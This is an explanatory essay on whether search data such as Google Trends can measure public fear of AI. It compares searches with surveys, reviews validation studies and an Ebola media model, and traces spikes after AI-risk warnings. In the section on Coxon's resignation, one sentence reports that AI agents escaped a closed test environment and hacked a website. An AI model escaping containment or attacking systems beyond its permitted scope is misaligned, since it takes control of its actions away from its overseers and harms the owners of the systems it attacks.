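The reasons for the increases are also uncertain. Agile Brand Guide's *Enterprise AI* (2025) reports that searches in the regulation category rose 256% and those in the privacy category rose 325% between 25 May and 22 June 2025. Allwork.Space linked the rise in regulation searches to new state policies in Texas and California. But the puzzling jump in searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" happened in the same weeks, so all four increases may share another cause.

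The emphasis on regulation and privacy suits nexos.ai, whose customers are businesses that want to manage their use of AI. Digital Journal published the results with comments from the company's head of product and a warning that firms lose track of sensitive data when staff use unapproved tools. The figures could still be right, but the company's interest in them is a reason to want the full list of keywords. In PCMA's report, the researchers say they hope most of the searchers "don't just worry" but use what they find to make better decisions, though their data cannot show how many were worried.

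### When a word changes its meaning

Even a well-chosen search phrase can stop being a useful measure. Until September 2026, "superintelligence" was a reasonable candidate for a list of search terms about existential risk. It usually meant a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and people who searched for it had probably come across a discussion of where AI might lead.

President Trump then adopted "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) reported his proposal on 23 September and pointed out that the term already had another meaning. He signed an executive order to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with the new name on 29 September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

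Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites and reports. The order defines the term as everything that US law already counts as artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations towards goals that people set, such as software that suggests what to watch next.

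Two weeks after the order, Cawley reported a threefold rise in US searches. People had many reasons other than fear to look up the new name. Open Magazine's *Artificial No More, Donald Trump Renames AI 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes a new government website, America.gov, that launched with the term. The White House also started a Super Intelligence competition for children, and a federal Super Intelligence Task Force issued guidance on corporate compliance, which gave compliance officers who used to search for "AI risk" a reason to search for "super intelligence" as well.

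Suppose Americans had searched for the phrase 100 times a week, 60 of them out of worry. If the new name added 200 weekly searches from people who were merely curious, the score would triple while worried searches stayed at 60. The worried share would drop from 60% to 20%, so the phrase would be a worse measure of fear when its score was at a record high.

Some of the new searchers may be afraid of AI, though. *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* (Charles, 2026) reports that CNN's data analyst Harry Enten argued the name could backfire on Trump because Americans fear AI that surpasses human intelligence. People also still use the word in its older sense. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, called for a ban on superintelligence in the week before Giella's article of 6 December. A peak in searches that week could come from Trump's use of the word, Sanders's, or both.

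The new name could also make fear appear to fall. If Americans began to type "is SI dangerous", a list of phrases containing "AI" would miss those searches. This is probably a small problem so far. Enten found that people in all 50 states had searched for "artificial intelligence" more than "super intelligence" over the previous month. That is compatible with Cawley's report, because searches for a phrase can triple and still be rare. Adding "SI" to the list would do more harm than good, since it would also match unrelated Spanish searches containing "si", which means "if".

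Spelling can partly separate the two meanings. Giella notes that the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while Trump's version is two. But people are careless about spaces when they search, and a topic might well combine both spellings. Data from other countries may be more useful. According to Cawley's headline, the rest of the world was ignoring the new name, so British or Australian searches for the word may still mean roughly what they did before. For the United States, it is safest to end the old series in mid-September 2026, much as Stephens-Davidowitz ended his search data before 2008.

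## How search interest compares with what people tell surveys

Surveys can show whether search interest tracks fear, because pollsters can ask people directly whether AI worries them. Search interest and the share of people who say they are worried often don't rise and fall together, since people search for many reasons and most worried people don't search in any given week.

### Why people search, and who does

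In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 Americans that ran from 31 March to 2 April, 47% of people described themselves as concerned about advances in AI, 31% as curious and 23% as scared, with more than one answer allowed. Someone with any of these feelings might search for "is AI dangerous", but so might a teacher preparing a lesson or a mother who wants reassurance before she lets her son use a chatbot. An illustrator who has lost clients to image generators may be more worried than any of them but have no reason to search.

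According to a review by Hölzl and colleagues, search data can measure an attitude only if changes in searches come from people who search because they hold that attitude. Google Trends does not record why people search, so researchers cannot check this from search data alone. Hölzl and colleagues also point out that search volumes often fluctuate widely while attitudes stay fairly stable.

Searches made for unrelated reasons distort a comparison less when they are constant across the places or times being compared. Stephens-Davidowitz found that areas with more searches for "God" were more religious, even though many searches were for the video game *God of War*. This can work if gamers are spread fairly evenly across the country. It would work less well for tracking religion over time, because each new game in the series would increase searches for "God" and look like a rise in religiosity.

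An invented example shows how far searches and concern can separate. Suppose a country has 10 million adults and half of them are concerned about AI. In an ordinary week, 1.5 in every 1,000 concerned adults search for "is AI dangerous", and so do 0.5 in every 1,000 of the others:

- In an ordinary week, concerned adults make 7,500 searches and the others make 2,500, for a total of 10,000.
- In a week with an alarming headline, everyone is twice as likely to search, so the total is 20,000. Search interest doubles from 50 to 100, while concern stays at 50%.
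- A year later there is no headline, but concern has risen to 60%. Concerned adults make 9,000 searches and the others make 2,000, for a total of 11,000. Search interest is 55.

A ten-point rise in concern would be important news to a pollster, but in search data it would appear as a 10% increase, which sampling error could easily hide if the query is rare. A headline could increase searches by ten times as much without changing anyone's mind.

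Growth in the number of worried people can explain only a limited rise in searches. If half of adults are already concerned, the number of concerned adults can at most double. If searches triple, at least some of the increase must come from people searching more often or from people who aren't concerned. People who were already worried may have become more worried, but search data cannot distinguish that from curiosity.

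The people who search are not a random sample of the public either. Some people have no internet access or use another search engine, and Hölzl and colleagues note that how often people use Google varies with age and economic status. A pollster who reaches too few older people can give their answers more weight. Researchers can't do this with Google Trends because they don't know who searched. Mellon (2013), in *Where and When Can We Use Google Trends to Measure Issue Salience?*, compared untested search data to a set of surveys with no information on whom the pollsters sampled or how they weighted the answers.

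The people who search for AI most may be unusually calm about it. Chapman University's annual survey of fears found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). If these heavy users also search for AI more often, they will have a large influence on any broad count of AI searches.

### Tests of search data as a measure of salience

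Ripberger's *Capturing Curiosity* (2011) compared searches about health care, global warming and terrorism with the amount of New York Times coverage each received. Such coverage was then the most common measure of public attention, and the two measures agreed across these issues. This supports using searches to measure attention, but news coverage prompts people to search, so the agreement doesn't show what the searchers felt.

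In *Internet search data and issue salience*, Mellon (2014) compared weekly Google searches with answers to a survey by the polling company Gallup, which regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. He considered whether the searches were really about the issue, then tested whether they rose and fell with Gallup's figures. Hölzl and colleagues add that he checked both series for long-term trends and seasonal patterns. Without that check, any two series that rise for several years will appear to be related.

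Searches tracked the survey on four issues, which were fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism. Mellon produced weekly measures of their salience from 2004 to 2010. Searches performed less well on other issues, and many plausible search terms did not track the survey. Sheppard writes in *Measurement Error in Issue Salience* that early studies tentatively supported using searches to measure salience in the United Kingdom, Spain and the United States.

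Searches have also matched what people know. Stiles and Grogan-Myers, in *Assessing Criterion Validity of Using Internet Searches*, compared searches about three US Supreme Court cases with a telephone survey on public awareness of the court's decisions. Searches predicted awareness in two of their three statistical models.

*Using Google Trends to Measure Issue Salience for Hard-to-Survey Populations* comes closest of these studies to measuring fear. It found that searches about deportation increased in response to Arizona's immigration law, Senate Bill 1070, and to the policies under discussion after Donald Trump's election. The study interprets the increases as anxiety among immigrants. That is plausible because many people who look up deportation have a personal reason to fear it, though lawyers and reporters search for it too. The method is attractive here because immigrants at risk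 of deportation are hard to survey, but that also makes the result hard to check.

These cases suggest when searches are likely to match survey answers. People need to use the same words for the issue over time. During the pandemic, as Hölzl and colleagues point out, people could search for "coronavirus", "covid" or "pandemic", so searches for one word could fall because people switched to another. The survey answers also need to vary enough for searches to follow them, and the survey has to run often enough to record the changes. Most importantly, people should have few reasons to search other than the problem itself.

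Search volume is a poor measure of concern about AI because people also search for AI products. A driver who looks up fuel prices probably cares what fuel costs, but most people who look up an AI company may just want to use its chatbot. Narrower phrases such as "AI extinction" avoid this problem but are often searched too rarely to give reliable scores.

Even a perfect match with Gallup's question would show only that searches measure salience, not that they measure concern. Most researchers don't run such tests. Of the 360 studies that Hölzl and colleagues reviewed, 60% used search data to measure salience and 22% used them to measure attitudes. Only 35% of all the studies checked whether their search terms measured what they were supposed to, and only 21% compared them with another measure of the same thing. Among the salience studies, 22% made any check, compared with about half of the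 attitude studies. The share of all studies that made any check fell from 44% in 2014 to 33% in 2021, as the method became more popular.

### What surveys find about AI

Among these surveys, Pew Research Center's form the longest yearly series on concern about AI. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the latest survey, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026 with 3,488 American adults, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

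The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. No change after 2023 has been much larger than the 2026 margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Searches about AI regulation, privacy, risk and safety multiplied in June 2025, and analysts treated them as signs of anxiety. Pew surveyed people from 9 to 15 June, during this surge, and found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI, almost the same as the 51% it found the previous August.

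This is only a partial refutation, because Pew asks which feeling is stronger. Its figure doesn't change when people who are already concerned become more so. Someone's worry about privacy could also grow without changing their overall view. But a large increase in the number of worried people should have shown up in Pew's figure.

Although overall concern held steady, McClain and Park report that from 2023 to 2026 it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. If younger adults account for a large share of AI searches, search interest could accurately reflect their growing concern but misrepresent the country as a whole.

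Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a project with Bentley University, reports a different trend. The share of respondents who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Another 52% said in 2026 that it does equal amounts of harm and good, and 9% said it does more good. Pew's figure moved by only two points in each of these periods. A search index that dipped in 2025 would have matched Gallup's results but not Pew's, and a researcher could have chosen whichever survey made the index look better.

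Gallup and Pew agree that young adults have become more negative about AI. In Gallup's surveys, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who see AI as doing more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Gallup also found that 70% of Americans consider themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Some of these people may have already formed an opinion and feel little need to search.

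### How the wording of a question changes the answer

Small differences in the wording of a survey question can affect the results more than several years of change in opinion. The table adds two surveys, one from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) that asked how risky people thought AI was, and one from Pew Research Center (2026) that asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reported the Pew results.

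| What the survey asked | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are you more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life, or equally both? | Pew Research Center, June 2026, 3,488 adults | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |
| Which words describe your feelings about advances in AI? | YouGov, March–April 2026, 1,099 adults | 47% concerned, 23% scared, 16% excited |
| Will AI's effects on society be positive or negative? | YouGov, same survey | 46% negative, 31% positive |
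| Will AI's effects on your own life be positive or negative? | YouGov, same survey | 28% negative, 31% positive |
| What effect will AI have on society over the next 20 years? | Pew Research Center, February 2026, 5,119 adults | 40% negative, 16% positive |
| Does AI do more harm or more good? | Gallup, 2026 | 39% more harm, 9% more good |
| How risky is AI for society? | University of Wisconsin–Madison, October 2025, 2,519 adults | 49% very or extremely risky |

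The share of Americans who are negative about AI ranges from 23% to 52%, depending on the question. Excitement varies proportionally more. Only 9% told Pew that they were more excited than concerned, but 35% were very or somewhat excited in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked about excitement separately. These results are compatible, since a person can be excited about AI but more concerned about it.

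People are also more pessimistic about society than about themselves. In the YouGov survey, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States, but only 36% of employed people were very or somewhat concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to it. Because the query "will AI take my job" is about the personal worry, searches for it could stay flat while more people come to expect AI to eliminate other people's jobs.

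In a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey of 1,770 American adults, conducted from 23 to 27 October 2025 with a margin of error of 3.1 points, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reported that most Americans think AI "will destroy humanity one day", which is stronger than calling it likely. Five months later, only 23% of Americans in the YouGov survey described themselves as scared. Many of those who consider the end of humanity likely are apparently not scared, or don't hold the view very firmly.

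The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. Yahoo/YouGov asked about the destruction of humanity after questions about AI content that passes for real, addiction to chatbots and sexual relationships with them. A survey that opened with AI in medicine might have put people in a different mood.

Asking about concern instead of likelihood gives a lower figure. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%. In a separate poll, YouGov asked the same about "a technology", and 41% were concerned. Since AI is a technology, the second figure ought to be at least as high as the first. Opinion may have shifted between the polls, but naming AI probably also makes the danger easier to imagine.

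Concern about AI also looks different when surveys ask about it alongside other dangers. YouGov found in 2023 that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war and 34% chose climate change. Someone who is concerned about AI may still leave it out of their three.

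Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears, conducted in the spring, ranked AI "harming the political process" third and AI hurting the economy seventh. Marketplace reported in October that this was the first time fears about AI had reached the top ten. But *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) listed only one fear under artificial intelligence, that it would replace people in the workforce, which 49.2% of Americans shared. Some of AI's rise in the ranking may therefore come from new questions. Marketplace did not mention extinction or loss of control among the AI fears it reported.

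All of these surveys mention the danger before asking about it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, instead asks people to list events that could cause human extinction, then counts how many name AI. This open question is the closest a survey comes to a web search, because people have to think of AI themselves. But it measures awareness, and someone may name AI as a possible cause without worrying about it.

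A search index could disagree with a survey because the index is poor or because the survey asked about something else. A fair test has to match search terms to survey questions in advance. For example, it would compare searches for "will AI take my job" with answers to a question about people's own jobs, and searches for "will AI kill us" with answers to one about extinction.

### The Coupled-NeuralHP study

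Rafe and Das compared searches with a survey in their Coupled-NeuralHP study, published in May 2026. They mainly wanted to find out whether AI patents and the public's response to AI influence each other.

The 20 search terms in their index of public response include "neural network", "computer vision", "self-driving car", "deepfake", "AI bias", "AI regulation" and "ChatGPT". A few of these concern possible harms, but none is about whether AI is dangerous. Because each term had its own scale, the researchers standardised the scores before applying principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the terms that captures as much of their variation as possible.

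That weighted sum, the first component, accounts for 58.8% of the variance. It would have accounted for little more than 5% if the 20 terms had been unrelated, so searches for them tended to rise and fall together. But the method cannot show why. Growing interest is a more likely common cause of searches for "machine learning" and "ChatGPT" than growing fear, and Rafe and Das describe the component as broad salience.

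A second component, which explains 13.1% of the variance, separates the later surge in searches about generative AI and governance from earlier patterns. The index leaves this component out, so it would omit some of the evidence if worry about AI grew faster than general interest during that surge.

For patents, they used 7.1 million US patent documents from 2014 to 2023 and an official classification of AI inventions into eight fields, such as speech and hardware. The model links patents and searches through two equations. Simplified, they are:

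rate of new patents in a field = baseline + effect of earlier patents + effect of public response

public response next month = part of this month's response + effect of this month's patents + a small correction + random noise

The first equation is a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. The model can turn off links between patents and public response that don't help. A separate formula predicts next month's searches from the current index, recent patent counts and the time of year.

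The researchers trained the model on data from 2014 to 2021, used 2022 to choose the best version, and tested it on 2023. They took the index's weights only from earlier months so that the model could not use future information.

The chosen model does not include an effect of public response on patents. Adding one raised the typical error in the patent forecasts from 471 to 488 publications. A simpler model based only on patents had an error of 532, but with just 12 test months, the chosen model's advantage over it could be due to chance.

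Evidence for an effect in the other direction, from patents to public response, is also weak. The model predicted searches no better than a simpler method that used past searches, patent counts and the calendar. Both had an error of 0.295. Turning off the model's links from patents to public response left its error unchanged. Removing patent counts from the forecasting formula raised the error by 0.020, but the uncertainty range was −0.033 to 0.052, so the true effect could be zero.

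The model kept links to public response from four of the eight patent fields, and it kept four in every version the researchers tried. They present this as a stable result. But they limited the model to half of the possible links, so it may have stopped at four only because of that limit.

Rafe and Das also ran 60 simulations in which they knew the true links. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their model scored 0.734 at recovering links from patents to public response, compared with 0.386 for a standard method. This shows that the model can find such links when they exist, but not that they exist in the real data. They also looked for a sudden change in the relationship during 2022. February, which they had included as a control because it had no major AI milestone, ranked first of the twelve months. November, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, ranked eleventh.

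### What three survey dates can show

The correlation of 0.57 that Rafe and Das found with Pew's survey rests on three dates. The standard test of whether such a correlation could be due to chance gives:

t = r × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²) = 0.57 × 1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.69

With three points, a correlation of 0.57 has a p-value of about 0.61. If the index and the survey were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur about 61% of the time. To pass the usual 5% threshold with three points, the correlation would have to be above 0.99. A correlation of 0.57 would need 13 survey dates to pass.

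Three points are too few to show much, so the result doesn't mean the index is bad. Rafe and Das acknowledge that the comparison provides limited validation and that Google Trends measures attention rather than attitudes. They didn't use the survey data in the model, so its forecasts don't depend on this comparison.

Even a strong correlation would not have made the index a measure of fear, because Pew asked people how much they had heard about AI, not how worried they were. Using Pew's question about concern would fix that mismatch, but that series has only six yearly figures so far, and almost all of its movement is the jump between 2022 and 2023. An index that is 0 in 2021 and 2022 and 1 in every year since records only that something changed in 2023, yet its correlation with Pew's six figures is 0.99. Searches that have little to do with fear, such as those for ChatGPT recipes, would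 probably correlate well too if they took off in 2023 and stayed popular. A monthly survey on concern would be much harder to match by accident, because a search index would have to follow the small rises and falls as well as the big jump.

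## How news of AI danger sets off searches

Searches jump within about a day of an alarming story about AI as people look it up, whereas Pew asks Americans about their concern over AI once a year. Searches fall again as people find what they wanted or lose interest, unless another alarming story appears. The size of the jump depends partly on how frightened people are, but also on how much coverage the story gets and how many people have yet to look it up.

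### The Ebola study

In autumn 2014, Americans searched for Ebola about as much as they had for flu at the start of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, though the United States had only four confirmed Ebola cases by the end of October. Major US news networks aired about 1,000 segments on the virus between 3 October and 5 November, according to a report cited in *Perceptions and plans for prevention of Ebola*.

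Towers, Afzal and colleagues (2015), in *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear*, used the Ebola episode in the United States to study how news affects searches. Flu searches come from both ill people and people who have seen the news, and the two are hard to separate. Almost nobody in the country had Ebola, so virtually all the searches about it came from curiosity or fear.

The researchers counted the Ebola videos that Fox News and MSNBC released each day over six weeks. They compared these counts with daily US searches for "Ebola", "Ebola symptoms" and "Do I have Ebola", which they chose to range from casual curiosity to possible panic. They took daily search scores from Google Trends and used monthly totals from Keyword Planner to convert those scores into estimated counts.

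They then adapted a model of how diseases spread, in which news "infects" people with interest in a subject. The model has three groups: people who might search but aren't yet interested (S), people whom a video has interested but who haven't searched yet (I), and people who have searched and moved on (R). Each day the groups change as follows:

change in S = −β × V × S ÷ N

change in I = β × V × S ÷ N − γ × I

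change in R = γ × I

V is the number of videos that day, N is the US population, and β is the strength of each video's effect. Interested people search at rate γ, so there are γ × I searches per day, and the average delay between video and search is 1 ÷ γ. As S shrinks, each new video can interest fewer people, which is how the model represents boredom.

| Search | Estimated searches in six weeks | Searches per video at the start (95% range) | Average delay | Variation the model explains |
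|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ebola" | 26,100,000 | 22,000 (17,000 to 31,000) | 0.7 days | 73% |
| "Ebola symptoms" | 4,240,000 | 4,000 (3,200 to 5,100) | 0.7 days | 76% |
| "Do I have Ebola" | 22,200 | 25 (16 to 71) | 3.8 days | 75% |

Suppose the networks had released ten videos at once early in the outbreak and none afterwards. The model would predict about 220,000 searches for "Ebola", with 76% on the first day, 18% on the second and 4% on the third. With no other searches, Google Trends would show scores of 100, 24 and 6.

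Later videos would have prompted far fewer searches because people got bored. The researchers estimated that news could prompt about 12% of Americans, or some 38 million people, to search for "Ebola". About two-thirds of them had done so by the end of October, so another video would have prompted roughly 7,000 searches instead of 22,000. An analyst could have mistaken that decline for a drop in fear, although people who had already searched might have been as worried as before.

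The model fits tweets about Ebola nearly as well. It explains 75% of the variation in tweets with the word "Ebola" and 65% in those that also mentioned symptoms. Each video set off about 180 tweets in a sample of at most 1% of all tweets, which implies at least 18,000 in total.

### What the Ebola searches say about fear

People searched for "Ebola" nearly 1,200 times as often as "Do I have Ebola", so the number of "Ebola" searches was a very poor measure of how many people thought they were infected. Towers and colleagues thought most "Ebola" searches were probably made out of curiosity.

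But the smaller figure understates fear in general. *Vaccination hesitancy* cites nationwide polls in which 68% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about a large US outbreak within the next year. Someone with that worry had no reason to ask "Do I have Ebola" and could easily have typed just "Ebola". The same problem arises with "will AI kill us", which few people type even if many consider it possible.

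The figure of 22,000 searches per video includes searches by people who heard the news elsewhere, because Towers and colleagues used the two networks' videos to represent all news coverage. Events may also have affected people directly. *Fear on the networks* compared 6.4 million tweets and Google search trends with 63 events in the outbreak. It found that tweets surged when there were new infections or when the disease reached a new area. Words that express fear seemed to become more common after infections and deaths. Most people learn about distant infections from the news, so the effect of an event is hard to separate from the effect of its coverage.

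As a stricter test, Towers and colleagues fitted the model to the first half of the period and used it to predict the second half. It explained 66% of the later variation in searches for "Ebola" and 74% for "Ebola symptoms", but only 37% for "Do I have Ebola". A simple regression on the number of videos, with no boredom effect, explained 62%, 50% and 15% respectively. The amount of news was therefore least useful for predicting the search closest to personal fear.

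News can also make people more afraid. *Media Messages and Perception of Risk for Ebola Virus Infection, United States* (Sell, Boddie et al., 2017) found that US stories often used messages that made the risk seem greater, and suggested that these may have added to public concern. But people also look up stories for other reasons. According to *Too Far to Care?*, the killing of a dog belonging to an infected Spanish nurse drew significant public attention in Western Europe. Someone who looked up the dog may well have felt sorry for it rather than afraid of Ebola.

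### How coverage and searches feed each other

Searches can also prompt coverage. Towers and colleagues tested this by reversing their model so that searches set off videos. The reversed version explained 32% to 35% of the variation, less than half as much as the original. The number of videos on one day also helped predict the next day's searches for "Ebola" and "Ebola symptoms", but searches did not significantly help predict the next day's videos.

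Daily data can miss a response that takes only a few hours. A reporter who sees "AI extinction" on Google's "Trending now" page in the morning can publish an article about it by lunchtime. Readers of that article may then search for the phrase, which gives other reporters a larger increase in searches to write about.

A report that searches for a term have risen can itself prompt more searches. When Cawley reported that US searches for "super intelligence" had tripled, some readers who had never heard the new term probably looked it up. Any further rise would then have been partly due to the report.

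### The warnings of spring 2023

The first large wave of public warnings about existential risk from AI came within a few weeks of a major product release:

- On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model for ChatGPT.
- On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter that called for a pause in training the most advanced AI systems.
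- On 29 March, Time magazine published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who argued that AI development should stop.
- In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks.
- On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a statement on the risk of extinction. AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) recalls that hundreds of scientists and industry figures signed it, including the heads of top US AI companies.

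Interest in existential risk rose quickly in spring 2023, but it is hard to say how much each event contributed because GPT-4, the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article came out in three consecutive weeks. A weekly chart of searches could show one long climb even if a daily chart would show three separate jumps.

The results also depend on the query. After the release of GPT-4, people had good reason to search for "AI" even if they had never heard about the letter. Blocles4u's "fear score" from April 2023 would have mixed searches prompted by the first two warnings with searches by curious newcomers. A phrase such as "AI extinction" would separate the two better, although scores for rare phrases are less reliable. People later cited search data from that spring when debating whether extinction warnings distract from present harms.

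The public conversation seems to have faded afterwards. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described how people had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the way attention usually fades after news. Pew's measure of concern, however, has stayed close to its 2023 level. The warnings may have contributed to the rise in concern that year, as may ChatGPT and everything else people learned about AI.

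### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a post on X quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

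The post had 86 million views by Wednesday morning, according to Harding in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, a column dated Thursday, Newton (2026) put the total at 159 million, so more than half of those views came within the first day. As interest fades, the view count can only level off, rather than fall as a search score would.

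*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with posts about two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours. By Newton's figure, Coxon's post had about 26 times as many views as Leike's.

These are views on X, and they can't be converted into Google searches. One person can view a post several times, which Lichtenberg overlooks when he refers to "over 100 million accounts". Many viewers scroll past without reading, and those who do read a post may not need Google to find out what the warning says. The view counts show that the warning spread very widely on X, but not how much searches rose that week.

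A rise in searches for "AI extinction" that month would also have had several possible causes:

- On 7 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that the world was unprepared, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.
- On the day Coxon resigned, Joe Rogan's podcast featured Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns.
- Later that week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI.
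- By 16 September, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind had also quit and warned that AI could "kill us all", according to Charles (2026), in *Senior Google DeepMind Safety Researcher Quits His Job*.
- On 23 September, the press reported President Trump's plan to rename AI, after which searches for "superintelligence" could be about the name.

Daily data from 7 to 10 September might help separate the first two days. After that, the stories overlap too much for anyone to attribute a particular share of searches to Coxon. Cawley reported in a mid-October headline that US search interest in "AI" was decreasing, but the decrease could reflect the new name, fading attention to the warnings, or a change in how often people searched for AI products.

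### Why Coxon's warning spread further

Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier warnings like Coxon's since 2023, all from people at leading AI companies or those who had left them. If people grew bored over years as they did during the six weeks of Ebola coverage, Coxon's warning should have drawn less attention. Towers and colleagues allowed for people to become interested again after searching, but found no significant evidence of it. However, six weeks is too short to show what happens after two or three years, when people have forgotten the earlier story and have new reasons to care.

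The wording had also become more direct. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical", but the passage he quotes is about safety culture and "shiny products" and doesn't mention anyone dying. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* describes Sharma's letter as full of poetry and says it warned of a world "in peril". Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone within four years was much easier to repeat.

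Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. This made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy former employee. According to Newton, Hubinger's reply drew another 41 million views. His support may have helped the story spread, but he had posted similar warnings for years without attracting this much attention, so a senior researcher's warning does not draw a huge audience by itself.

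People were also angrier about AI by then, often for reasons that had nothing to do with extinction. According to Lichtenberg, opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind AI, became a majority view in February and March 2026. By September, a Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 64% of respondents did not think it was good to build them rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says much of the backlash had centred on tangible concerns such as jobs, deepfakes and power bills until Coxon resigned.

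Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reports that OpenAI's AI agents had recently escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The incident gave the public a real example of loss of control, in which an AI system did something its makers had not intended.

The media also played a part. According to *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. He then gave a series of interviews. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he had a Wikipedia article by Wednesday, the day after he spoke out. Wikipedia requires significant coverage of a person before it accepts an article about them, so the news stories helped create a page for searchers to find.

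Lichtenberg also suggests that an availability cascade was at work. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use this term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible to others.

Coxon's warning spread in a way that could produce a cascade. Forlini writes that an arts reporter asked her in a group chat what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and that the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Crow gave her followers no new information about whether AI was dangerous, but they heard once more that it might be.

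A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claim. The idea is also hard to test, because one can use it to explain why one warning spreads and also why a similar one doesn't, by saying that the second never reached enough people to start a cascade. Lichtenberg himself notes that small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, may decide whether a warning spreads.

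*AI could kill all humans!* (Stewartson, 2026) points out that an investor's post about AI progress, "Something Big Is Happening", drew well over 100 million views in February 2026, the same month that Sharma's resignation reached about 1 million. An AI post could therefore reach a huge audience without a resignation or the public mood of September, so the data-centre backlash alone can't explain why Coxon's post did so much better than Sharma's.

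Sharing also limits how well the Ebola model would apply to Coxon's warning. Towers and colleagues included a term for people spreading interest to one another, but dropped it because they found no significant evidence of that effect. A model of searches after Coxon's warning would probably need that term. Without it, searches that began in a group chat would be attributed to news coverage.

### Whether concern rose with attention

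Several journalists concluded that the public had become more afraid. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, wrote that people were "far more afraid", and Newton wrote that public sentiment was changing rapidly in one direction. Some people clearly were frightened. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, describes a mother who stopped abruptly when she read the warnings on social media while walking home from taking her children to school.

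A Politico poll that month appeared to support this. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 18 September 2026) reported that most Americans in the poll accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. The headline's "terrified" goes further than that result, since people can think AI might destroy humanity without feeling scared.

The "now" in the headline is also doubtful. In October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned, 53% of Americans in the Yahoo/YouGov survey already thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) adds that 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. These views may have prepared people to accept Coxon's warning, but a majority in September 2026 would not necessarily be new.

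The two polls can't show how much opinion changed, because their questions were different. It is easier to agree that AI could destroy humanity than that it is likely to. To measure a change, a pollster would have to ask the same question in the same way before and after 8 September.

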